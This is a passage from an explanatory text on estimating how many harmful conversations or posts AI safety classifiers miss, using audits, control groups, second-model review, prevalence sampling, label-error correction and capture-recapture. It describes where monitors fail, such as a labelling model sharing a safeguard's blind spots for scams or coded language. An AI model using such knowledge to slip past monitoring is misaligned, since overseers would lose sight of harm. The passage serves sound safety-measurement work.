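About 122,000 discussions had neither a toxic label nor a human check. If 0.083% of them were toxic, that would be roughly 100 misses. With 946 discussions labelled toxic, recall would then be about 90%. The interval allows for between 28 and 260 misses, or a recall of 97% to 78%. The accuracy figure is little help in detecting such misses, because a program that labelled every discussion non-toxic would also have been right about 99.2% of the time.

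The audit also shows that the targeted check found around 60% of the model's misses, correcting 155 and leaving about 100. That was a good result for 16 hours of reading, but the researchers only know about the other 40% because they also audited 4,800 randomly chosen discussions. Three of the four misses in that random sample were disagreements over tone in discussions that closed without a resolution, which suggests checking more discussions of that kind next.

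### Letting some fraud through

Auditors can't judge a blocked payment by reading it, as they usually can with a chatbot conversation. Fraud departments therefore keep control groups, in which they approve a fixed percentage of transactions regardless of the software's recommendation, including some it flags as suspicious.

Suppose a shop receives 100,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and puts 1% of all payments into a control group. The group will contain 1,000 payments, about ten of them fraudulent. When the card issuers' notices arrive, the shop can check how many of those frauds its software would have blocked. If the answer is seven of ten, the estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 93%. The shop can also use the control group to see how many honest customers the software would have turned away.

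With this control group, the shop lets through seven frauds that it could have prevented. To halve the width of the interval, it would need a control group about four times as large and would let through about 28. Tax and colleagues describe the cost of control groups as high for this reason. Some frauds will also go uncounted because the cardholder never notices them.

Alternatively, a shop can approve suspicious payments selectively, favouring those where the expected loss is small or the model is most uncertain. This yields more information for the money. But if the shop never approves large suspicious payments, it will learn nothing about fraud involving them. To estimate total fraud, it has to give every payment a known, nonzero chance of getting through.

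Banks face a similar problem with loans, because they find out whether an applicant would have repaid only if they lend the money. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) argue that approving everyone for a while would be impractical because the losses could be very large. Their method separates applicants who resemble enough past borrowers with known outcomes from those the bank knows little about. The bank relies on its classifier for the first group and approves some of the second as an experiment. In every round, the method caps the expected share of approved loans that go bad.

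In tests on two public datasets, the method improved the data for all groups but slightly reduced performance. The guarantee applies only if the bank's original lending rules already kept bad loans below the cap. The cap also limits only how many loans go bad, and borrowers are harmed too when they take on debts they can't repay.

Control groups are easiest to defend when the losses are small and the company can refund them. The same reasoning would not justify ignoring a threat against a child to see whether the user carries it out. Auditing unflagged conversations is less troubling in this respect, because the safeguard has already let them through and reading them does not add to the harm.

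### How quickly an audit goes out of date

An audit describes the period its sample came from, but the company usually wants to know about the present. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no amount of past auditing alone can close this gap.

The proof concerns the payments that software is approving today, whose outcomes nobody yet knows. The argument uses two possible worlds with identical records up to now. In one, none of today's approved payments is fraudulent, and in the other, all of them are. A rule based only on the records must reach the same decision in both worlds, so it can't guarantee that today's fraud rate is below any limit short of 100%.

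Nobody expects the second world. The company still has to make an assumption about how fast fraud can change, and past records can inform that assumption without proving that it will hold. If L is the most that the fraud rate can rise per day, Deng's limit is

highest plausible rate today = highest plausible rate in the audits + L × average age of the audits

In one example, a company wants to approve payments automatically only if fewer than 2% of them are fraudulent. Its 6,643 audits found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. After allowing for chance and for the number of thresholds it tried, the highest plausible rate was 1.906%, so the company could go ahead if it assumed no change. But the audits were 15 days old on average. If the fraud rate could rise by just 0.01 percentage points a day, the limit would be about 2.06% and the company would have to choose a stricter threshold. (The rate among the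 payments approved that day turned out to be 1.5%.)

Older evidence also increases the number of audits required, because the fraud rate may have risen since the audits were done. By the rule of three, if the company found no fraud, about 150 audits would show at the 95% level that the rate was below 2%. If the rate could have risen by one percentage point since then, the audits would need to show that it had been below 1%, which would take about 300. If it could have risen by two points, no number of audits would be enough.

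Deng tested the framework on several public datasets. Human analysts carried out the audits and also reviewed cases that lacked enough evidence for automatic treatment. In IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, with a three-day wait for results, analysts had to review 27.0% of payments when the audit rate was 5%. At an audit rate of 10%, this fell to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed the software to approve more payments. It then rose to 29.5% at an audit rate of 20% and 37.6% at 30%, as the audits themselves took up more time.

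The best audit rate depends on the circumstances. A rate of 20% produced the least work on two other datasets, one of card payments and one of cryptocurrency transactions, when results came back immediately. Deng also simulated the audits and the delays, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't establish what a real fraud department would save. The results depend heavily on how the fraud rate is assumed to change. On IEEE-CIS, the software could handle 84.4% of payments if the fraud rate was stable, but only 5.4% if it might rise by 0.05 percentage points a day.

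### Having a second model read the traffic

Deng's system can send cases to human analysts when it lacks evidence. A chatbot company with a million conversations a month can't rely on people in the same way, but it can have another AI model read far more than its staff could. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes an early system of this kind, which used a language model to summarise conversations, grouped similar summaries into clusters and wrote a short description of each cluster.

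To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic ran Clio on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. Anthropic compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.71.

Clusters with high ratings and few flags pointed to possible misses. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored, extremely violent and sexual novel, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages only approximate recall, since some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable. In other clusters, the classifiers often flagged harmless conversations, such as discussions of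 the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Clio could also find harm that a reader of single conversations would overlook. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic found that the accounts were working together and removed them. A reviewer doing a random audit could have read several of those conversations without noticing anything wrong.

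The method had a serious weakness for estimating unseen misses because Anthropic treated the second model's ratings as the truth, so the comparison could not reveal harm that both models overlooked. *Clio* acknowledges that the system could not prove that a behaviour was absent. The system also looked for patterns across many conversations, which made it unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

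More recent systems review conversations more closely and on a larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking to check the final response in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave, not how often a safeguard misses a harmful user. One preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, a tenth of the rate of misses in the chatbot example. By the rule of three, even a perfect grader would need about 100,000 conversations without a single case to support that hypothesis.

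Reviewers would then spend most of their time on the second model's false alarms. In the random sample that clinicians checked, the model that screened Ash's conversations wrongly marked five of the 594 conversations without risk, or 0.84%. A model with the same error rate would wrongly mark about 8,400 of the chatbot company's unflagged conversations. Even if it also found all 300 misses, reviewers would have to read about 29 marked conversations for each miss, which is still far fewer than the roughly 3,300 they would have to read at random.

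Someone also has to audit the conversations that the second model passes, as the researchers did for Ash and GitHub. This matters most when the two models were trained on similar data, because they may miss the same coded language.

Anthropic has since changed Clio's name to Anthropic Insights and begun to let outsiders use it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes, so they could not open a conversation to check an answer. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories and that such errors were hard to catch. Testing the questions on a public collection of chats helped, but some questions that worked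 well there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.

Some of these errors would exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or studying only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. Only the first remedy suits a search for misses, because the second would exclude all of them.

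### Privacy and the conversations left out

Out of 10,000 unflagged conversations, about 9,997 would come from people who gave the company no reason to read them. Some will have discussed an illness, a divorce or trouble at work. Companies can reduce the intrusion, but the usual precautions also make an audit less useful.

One precaution is to remove names and account details before anyone reads the text. The studies of Ash and ChatGPT both used de-identified conversations. These are enough to estimate a rate, but a reviewer who finds an imminent threat can't warn anybody if the company can't trace the conversation to an account. When Anthropic used Clio for safety, a small number of authorised staff could trace results to individual accounts and act on them.

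Another precaution is to show people only summaries. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring further protections. It had given specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data released in the trial, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues object that this test did not consider an attacker like theirs. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what it would gain.

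Annamalai and colleagues favour systems with formal privacy guarantees, such as Urania. These guarantees generally limit how much any one conversation can affect the published result. They suit research into how millions of people use a chatbot, but a company looking for three harmful conversations in 10,000 needs each of those three to affect the result.

Companies also leave out some conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. Clio's safety investigations left out certain customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

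There are good reasons for each of these exclusions, but an excluded conversation has no chance of being sampled. The company could scale up its estimate if harm were equally common everywhere, but it has no evidence of that, and a user who is planning something harmful has an obvious reason to prefer a temporary chat. Suppose a fifth of the chatbot company's unflagged conversations were exempt from audits and contained half of its 300 misses. An audit of the rest would correctly estimate 150 misses there. If the company assumed that misses were just as common in the exempt conversations, it would estimate a total of about 190 instead of 300.

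## Measuring how much harmful content people see

An audit like the ones above counts every conversation once. Large social platforms, where one post may reach ten people and another ten million, instead estimate prevalence as the share of views in a day or a quarter that were of rule-breaking content. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Meta samples views and labels the content seen, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one.

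View-based prevalence and recall can change independently. Suppose ten posts break the rules on a day when posts on a platform get ten million views. The platform's software removes nine of them before anyone sees them, and the tenth gets 5,000 views. Recall is 90% and prevalence is 0.05%. If the tenth post had gotten only 20 views, recall would still be 90%, but prevalence would be 0.0002%.

Prevalence also covers more than misses. Meta counts views of harmful posts that nobody ever detected or reported, but also views of posts that the software detected too late, that were waiting for review, or that a reviewer wrongly let stand. A platform could therefore have high prevalence even if its safeguard eventually flagged every harmful post. And because prevalence is a percentage of all views, it falls when people watch more harmless videos, even if just as many people see harmful ones.

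### Removals and automated detection

Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and detected more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026). A higher count next year could mean that people posted more of this material or that Meta found a larger share of it.

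The share of removed content that software finds first can be just as misleading. When Facebook began publishing this figure for hate speech, it was 23.6%. By October 2021 it was over 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). But Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites an internal estimate, made public by the former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook acted on only 3–5% of the hate speech on its platform.

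Both figures can be true. If users posted 100,000 hateful comments and Facebook removed 4,000, including 3,900 found by its software, the software would have found 97.5% of the removed comments, but Facebook would have removed only 4% of the hateful comments. Facebook disputed the criticism and pointed to its prevalence figures. Low prevalence doesn't refute the leaked estimate, because Facebook also limits how many people see some problematic posts without removing them.

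### How Pinterest measures prevalence every day

Few views are of harmful content, so a plain random sample of views contains very little of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, has run daily for more than a year to address this problem.

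It starts by giving every post that anyone viewed that day a weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect a post's weight. With both set to 1, the weight is essentially the post's views multiplied by its score. The tiny constant ε gives even a post with a score of zero some chance of selection. New posts may not have a score yet, so Pinterest gives them a stand-in, such as the day's median score.

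The system then draws posts at random. On each draw, the chance p of picking a particular post is that post's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A language model that can also interpret images receives each drawn post and the written policy, and returns a verdict with a short reason. The risk score does not affect the verdict. Before Pinterest uses a model for this, the model has to do well on a "gold set" of examples that experts have labelled. People then check a random sample of its daily verdicts.

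Finally, the system corrects for having favoured risky posts:

estimated prevalence = Σ (views × verdict ÷ p) ÷ Σ (views ÷ p)

The sums cover the sampled posts, and the verdict is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In a small sample, a post's inclusion probability is roughly p times the number of draws, so dividing by p has the same effect as dividing by the inclusion probability.

With ν and γ at 1, the formula becomes simple enough to work by hand. Popular posts are already more likely to enter the sample, so the views cancel out and each post counts as 1 ÷ risk score. Suppose the system draws 100 posts, half with a score of 0.5 and half with a score of 0.01:

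| Risk score | Posts drawn | Violating | Each counts as | Weighted total | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | | 5,100 | 40 |

The estimated prevalence is 40 ÷ 5,100, or 0.8%, although 20% of the sample broke the rules. If the system had drawn 100 posts by views alone, it would have found less than one violation on average.

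In three policy areas at Pinterest, samples that used risk scores contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating posts as samples of the same size based on views alone. The language model costs about 95% less per label than human reviewers do. On examples labelled by experts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5% of the reviewers'. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence. It can also use one sample to compare countries, or the home feed with search results.

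Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with user reports, even when they counted only reports that Pinterest had confirmed. A company that relied on confirmed reports could easily misjudge whether its users were seeing more harmful content or less. Dobi and colleagues all work at Pinterest, however, and did not publish the correlation coefficient or the prevalence figures, which are confidential.

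### Harm that gets a low risk score

The weights make such a sample efficient, but they also let a single post change the estimate a lot. If one of the 50 low-scoring posts in the table had broken the rules, it would have counted 100 times and raised the estimate from 0.8% to 2.7%. Pinterest's samples are far larger, but Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted posts can still distort a day's figure when violations are very rare.

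The chatbot company faces the same difficulty. Each of its conversations has one reader, so only the risk scores matter. Suppose it divides its 995,000 unflagged conversations into two groups, the 50,000 with the highest scores and the other 945,000, and reviewers read 5,000 from each.

| | 50,000 highest scores | Other 945,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual misses | 240 | 60 |
| Inclusion probability | 10% | 0.53% |
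| Misses found, on average | 24 | 0.3 |
| Typical 95% range for the total | about 150–360 | 0 to about 567 |

Among the high-scoring conversations, the reviewers will find around 24 misses, which correctly suggests a total of about 240. The low-scoring conversations contain 60 misses, but the reviewers have a 73% chance of finding none, in which case the rule of three gives an upper limit of 567. If they find one, their estimate will be 189, so no result can give them the true figure.

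A plain random audit of 10,000 conversations put the total number of misses between 60 and 870. Splitting the same amount of reading between the score groups raises the bottom of that range considerably but hardly lowers the top. The standard error, which is the estimate's typical distance from the truth, falls from about 170 misses to about 117. A plain audit would have to be twice as large to do as well. More than four-fifths of the remaining variance comes from the low-scoring group.

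Concentrating even more on the suspicious conversations would make the estimate worse. Statisticians call this kind of division stratified sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) sets out a formula for the best split, in which the number of reviews in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. Here, about 6,900 of the 10,000 reviews should go to the low-scoring group. A company can't know the standard deviations in advance, so Wei and colleagues estimate them from a small pilot sample. In their simulation with comments from news sites, the best version of the method needed about half as many labels as plain random sampling.

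Even so, harmful content that the classifier scores lowest takes the most reviewing to measure. Reviewers would have to read about 378,000 low-scoring conversations to find 24 of the 60 misses in that range.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook could collect only about 1,000 labels a day for each policy, while some violations made up as little as one item in 100,000. At that rate, a simple random sample would contain a violation about once every 100 days. Facebook therefore combined up to 30 days of labels and, for rare violations, reported an upper limit on prevalence to regulators instead of a best estimate. According to its model, there was a 97.5% chance that the true prevalence was no higher than this limit.

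To calculate the limit, Torabi and colleagues divided items into bands by risk score and assumed, before looking at the labels, that each band contained a small fraction of a violation. Without such an assumption, a sample with no violations would produce an estimate of zero for the whole platform. But the assumption can also dominate the result. With five bands, 6,000 labels in each and no violations found, the average estimate would be 0.0033%, which is more than three times too high if the true rate is one in 100,000. Such estimates are cautious, but they are of little use for telling whether a very rare harm is becoming more common.

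Language models have since made labels much cheaper. Pinterest's system can process more than a million items a day, so a system of that size could label all 945,000 low-scoring conversations. That would remove the sampling error, and the model's labeling mistakes would become the main problem.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose a labeller recognises a fraction r of the harmful items and wrongly marks a fraction f of the harmless ones. The share it marks as harmful is then

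measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

*Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* (Resnick, Wu and Park, 2023) gives an example that fits the formula. In it, human raters recognise 70% of harmful items and wrongly mark 10% of harmless ones. If half of all items are harmful, the raters mark 40% as harmful. The correction gives (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or 50%, the true share.

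Resnick and colleagues reach the same answer in a different way. In their example, an item that a rater marks as harmful has an 87.5% chance of being harmful, and an unmarked item has a 25% chance. Applying these probabilities to the 40% of items that are marked and the 60% that are not also gives 50%. However, the probabilities hold only while half of the items are harmful. If prevalence fell to 10%, the raters would mark 16% of items, and the old probabilities would give an estimate of 35%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would correctly give 10% if r and f had not changed.

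When harm is rare, small errors in f can greatly distort the corrected estimate. Suppose a model labels all 995,000 unflagged conversations in the chatbot example, recognises 90% of the misses and wrongly marks only 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It marks about 270 misses and 995 harmless conversations, so the uncorrected total is more than four times the true figure of 300. With exact values of r and f, the formula recovers the true figure. But if the company believed that f was 0.12%, it would estimate about 80 misses, and if it believed 0.08%, about 520.

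To measure f to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the company would need about 380,000 conversations reliably judged harmless. Having people check the 1,265 marked conversations, as in a random audit, would take much less work and leave only r to estimate.

Pinterest monitors both error rates but leaves the correction out of its main figure to keep the figure simple. Dobi and colleagues add that, in many policy areas, the labeller's decisions and the mix of topics cause more of the figure's day-to-day variation than sampling does. A larger sample would not reduce the variation from those two sources.

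### When the labeller and the safeguard share a blind spot

To measure r, the company needs harmful examples that it found without the model's help. Suppose the labelling model, like the safeguard, recognises threats but mistakes scams for ordinary business emails. Of the safeguard's 300 misses, 100 are threats and 200 are scams. The model finds only the threats, so the company estimates the safeguard's recall at 700 out of 800, or 87.5%, when it is really 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.

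The Rogan-Gladen correction won't help if the company measures r on harmful conversations that the safeguard flagged. The model will recognise nearly all of those, so r will look close to 100%. The error can even grow if the company uses the model's labels to improve the safeguard. Once the safeguard catches all 100 threats, the measured number of misses will fall to zero, while users continue to prepare 200 scams a month.

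Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models, whose scores only influence which posts enter the sample. This is sensible, but both kinds of model could still miss the same harms. People check a random part of the sample and could catch these misses, but they will see few examples of any harm that is both rare and scored low by the enforcement models.

### What platforms publish

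In 2024, Wei and colleagues knew of only three platforms that published prevalence figures: Facebook, YouTube and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Meta now updates its figures for Facebook and Instagram twice a year. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as stable in most areas in the first half of 2026, with these exceptions:

| Share of views | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
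|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

The company attributes the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise in violent content to world events. It puts its precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven or twelve enforcement actions is a mistake.

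These ranges are only about 0.01 percentage points wide, but a change in labelling can move the figures much further. At the end of 2025, measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says prevalence only "appeared to increase" because the company had improved its reviewers' training and procedures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for several increases in the previous quarter. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier prevalence figures were too low.

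The change in labelling makes long-term comparisons unreliable. Violent and graphic content made up 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook at the end of 2024, before Meta cut back its automated enforcement, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The latest figure is about three times as high, but some of that increase comes from the new labelling.

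The next change may be harder to interpret. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The fall in nudity on Facebook appeared in the following report, so the new method could account for part of it. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta is also moving more of its human review work to language models. If similar models remove content and label the sample, they may miss the same harmful content, which would make prevalence look lower than it is.

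YouTube publishes a single Violative View Rate, which estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking any of its rules except those on spam. Each quarter, reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.09–0.11% in the third quarter of 2021, and was 0.10–0.11% three years later, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Changes to the rules also affect the rate. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which raised the rate slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

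When YouTube introduced the figure, it declined to disclose the total number of views behind it, NZ Herald reported. At a rate of 0.1%, every billion views would include a million views of videos that broke the rules. Readers also can't use YouTube's rate to tell whether YouTube is safer than Facebook, because the companies have different rules and Meta reports each type of violation separately.

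### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can examine how a platform produces its figures if the platform lets them. Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022) lists the controls that one such assessment covered, including those on how Meta collects prevalence data, moves it between systems and combines it into published figures. Such an assessment can show that a company follows its procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that reviewers label the sample correctly or that the rules cover the right harms.

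Researchers can also make their own estimates where content is public. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) did this for 97 popular Reddit communities (subreddits). Earlier researchers had saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Park and colleagues used these data to train a classifier for each subreddit that predicted what its moderators would remove. They treated a comment as suspicious if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers predicted its removal. Trained crowd workers then judged a sample of the suspicious comments against eight norms that most of the subreddits shared, such as rules against personal attacks and bigotry.

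An estimated 6.25% of the comments still online from 2016–17 broke at least one norm (95% interval 5.36% to 7.13%), as did 4.28% of those from December 2020 (2.50% to 6.26%). Moderators had removed only about one in 20 violating comments in the first period and one in ten in the second.

Park and colleagues also had to allow for violations that the classifiers missed. In a hand-checked sample of 400 comments from the first period that the classifiers had passed, four (about 1%) broke a norm, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.3% to 2.5%. On r/videos, where the classifiers passed about three-quarters of comments, missed violations could therefore add 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points to the estimate.

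The study counted comments instead of views, so a comment that hardly anyone scrolled down to had the same weight as one at the top of a popular thread. Some subreddits also deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments. The study's figure can't be compared with Facebook's estimate at the time that hate speech made up about 0.1% of views, because the Reddit norms covered much milder behaviour. The finding that moderators removed few of the violations is more informative, since it compares comments on the same platform by the same standard.

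Outsiders who can't draw a random sample have fewer options. TrustLab, a company that monitors harmful content, hires people to search for sensitive topics on social platforms and calculates how many of the top five results are harmful. It paid Resnick and colleagues to assess the method. They pointed out that TrustLab has no access to the platforms' search logs, so it can't know whether real users make the same searches. Its contractors' accounts may also get different results from those of ordinary users. Resnick and colleagues recommended choosing topics by a fixed, repeatable process, because otherwise an apparent difference between two countries could come from the choice of searches.

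A narrower study can avoid some of these problems. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before and after Meta relaxed its moderation. It found a sharp rise in violent threats, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. The study is direct evidence of what people wrote to those politicians, but it doesn't show how many people saw the threats or what happened elsewhere on Facebook.

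### Measuring accuracy under European law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that accuracy in the literal sense, the share of correct decisions, would be a poor indicator. They tested a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones.

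Wei and colleagues propose that platforms report precision and recall instead, and link each to a right that EU law protects. Low precision means a platform removes a lot of lawful speech, which restricts freedom of expression. Low recall means discriminatory content stays up, which weakens protection against discrimination. The law also protects the freedom to run a business, so the measurement shouldn't cost too much. To estimate a miss rate of 0.1% to within 20%, a platform would need about 96,000 labels from a plain random sample. The chatbot company, whose miss rate is 0.03%, would need about 319,000. Stratified sampling would reduce these numbers, but Wei and colleagues want people to provide the final labels, because a classifier's errors would bias the result.

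The European Commission has since explicitly asked for recall, but a platform's figure still depends on which content it tests. Wei and colleagues suggest that a platform could test either everything visible on it or only what users have reported. Reported content matters legally, because a platform can become liable if it leaves illegal material up after a report. But testing only reported content would bring back the selection bias of manual escalations.

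Wei and colleagues note that a company can calculate recall from prevalence by comparing the violations it removed with those that remain. This works only if both are counted in the same unit, either posts or views. Meta publishes the number of posts it acts on but reports prevalence as a share of views, so outsiders can't combine the two. Wei and colleagues think recall based on views may be more appropriate for Snapchat, where most content isn't public.

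To show that recall is measurable in practice, the researchers estimated it for personal attacks on six subreddits in December 2022. It ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers could not read the removed comments and assumed that all of them were personal attacks. That probably inflates the figure especially for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments. The estimates are also rough, because the researchers labelled 400 comments per subreddit and calculated that they would have needed about 5,000 to measure the attacks remaining on r/legaladvice to within 20%.

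## Estimating unseen cases from overlapping reports

Audits and prevalence samples require people to read many more conversations. The chatbot company already has two lists of harmful conversations, the 700 that its safeguard flagged and the 240 that people escalated, and it could try to use them to estimate how many are on neither list. The usual method is capture-recapture, which estimates an unknown total from the overlap between two incomplete lists.

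Ecologists developed it to count animals. A biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist catches 50 fish and finds marks on ten of them. If marked fish are as easy to catch as the others, about a fifth of the fish in the lake have marks, so the lake contains about 500. In general,

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both

The safeguard's 700 flags are the marks, and the 240 escalations are the second catch. The two lists have 210 conversations in common, so the estimated total is 700 × 240 ÷ 210, or 800 harmful conversations. The company knows of 730, which leaves an estimated 70 unseen misses. The true figures are 1,000 harmful conversations and 270 unseen misses.

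With an estimated total of 800 cases, recall is 700 ÷ 800, or 87.5%. This equals the share of escalated cases that were flagged (210 of 240). Both calculations give the true recall only if people are as likely to escalate a missed case as a flagged one.

A confidence interval gives no warning of the error. For small samples, researchers often use a version of the formula by Chapman, as in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of two sources of disease reports:

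estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (cases on both + 1) − 1

Applied to the company's figures, this again gives 800, with a 95% interval of about 768 to 831. The interval accounts only for chance, so it can miss the true total if an assumption is wrong. With ten times as many conversations in the same proportions, it would run from about 7,900 to 8,100, even though the true total would be 10,000.

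The company also has to recognise when a case is on both lists. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* matched patients by date of birth, sex, postcode and the date of their blood sample. But a woman who complains about a threatening message may not be able to identify the conversation that produced it. If investigators wrongly recorded 20 of the 210 shared cases as unflagged, the estimate would rise to 884, which is closer to the truth only because this error partly cancels another.

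### When both lists contain the easy cases

People escalate 30% of the harmful conversations that the classifier flags but only 10% of those it misses, because people and classifiers tend to recognise the same obvious cases. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would produce, and the estimated total is too low.

Disease statistics have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that cases enter France's hospital database largely through diagnoses coded by hospital doctors, who are often also responsible for notifying the other registers. An infection that a doctor overlooks may therefore be missing from both.

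Dependence can also make the estimate too high, when people are less likely to escalate conversations that the safeguard flagged. In the earlier example of a safeguard that blocks messages at once, people escalated only 14 of the 700 harmful conversations it flagged and 30 that it missed. Capture-recapture would give 700 × 44 ÷ 14, or 2,200 harmful conversations, more than twice the true number.

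The odds ratio measures how strongly two lists depend on each other. For every 490 flagged conversations that nobody escalates, people escalate 210, so the odds of escalation are 210 ÷ 490, or 0.43. For misses, the odds are 30 ÷ 270, or 0.11. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.86. If the lists were independent, it would be 1. The number of unseen misses is then

unseen misses = odds ratio × (flagged only × escalated only ÷ both) = odds ratio × (490 × 30 ÷ 210) = odds ratio × 70

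| Odds ratio | Unseen misses | All harmful conversations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 765 | 92% |
| 1 | 70 | 800 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 140 | 870 | 80% |
| 4 | 280 | 1,010 | 69% |
| 10 | 700 | 1,430 | 49% |

The company can't tell from its two lists which row describes its situation, because it would need the number of unseen misses to calculate the odds ratio. Every row fits its three known counts perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not help it choose between them.

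Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that this holds for any number of lists. Models that fit the known cases equally well can produce arbitrarily different totals, so a good fit is not evidence that an estimate is right. They want researchers to state the assumption that connects the known cases to the unknown ones and to defend it using what they know about how the lists were compiled. If no assumption is defensible, they recommend publishing no estimate.

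One example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four organisations had compiled lists that together contained 4,400 deaths. The American Bar Association's list had 1,528 and Human Rights Watch's had 685, with 108 on both. If those two lists were independent, the total would be 1,528 × 685 ÷ 108, or about 9,700. An earlier analysis had used all four lists and a more complicated assumption about how they interact. Under that assumption, the estimate is about 16,900, with an interval from 5,300 to 28,600.

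Aleshin-Guendel and his co-authors prefer the lower figure. Both organisations interviewed refugees across similar areas, and neither tried to include or exclude people who had already spoken to the other. But Human Rights Watch chose some regions because refugees had reported abuses there, which could have made deaths on its list more likely to appear on the other, so the researchers repeated the calculation with stronger dependence. An odds ratio of 1.1 raises the estimate to about 10,500, and one of 1.4 raises it to about 12,900. Matching the earlier analysis's figure would require an odds ratio of about 2.

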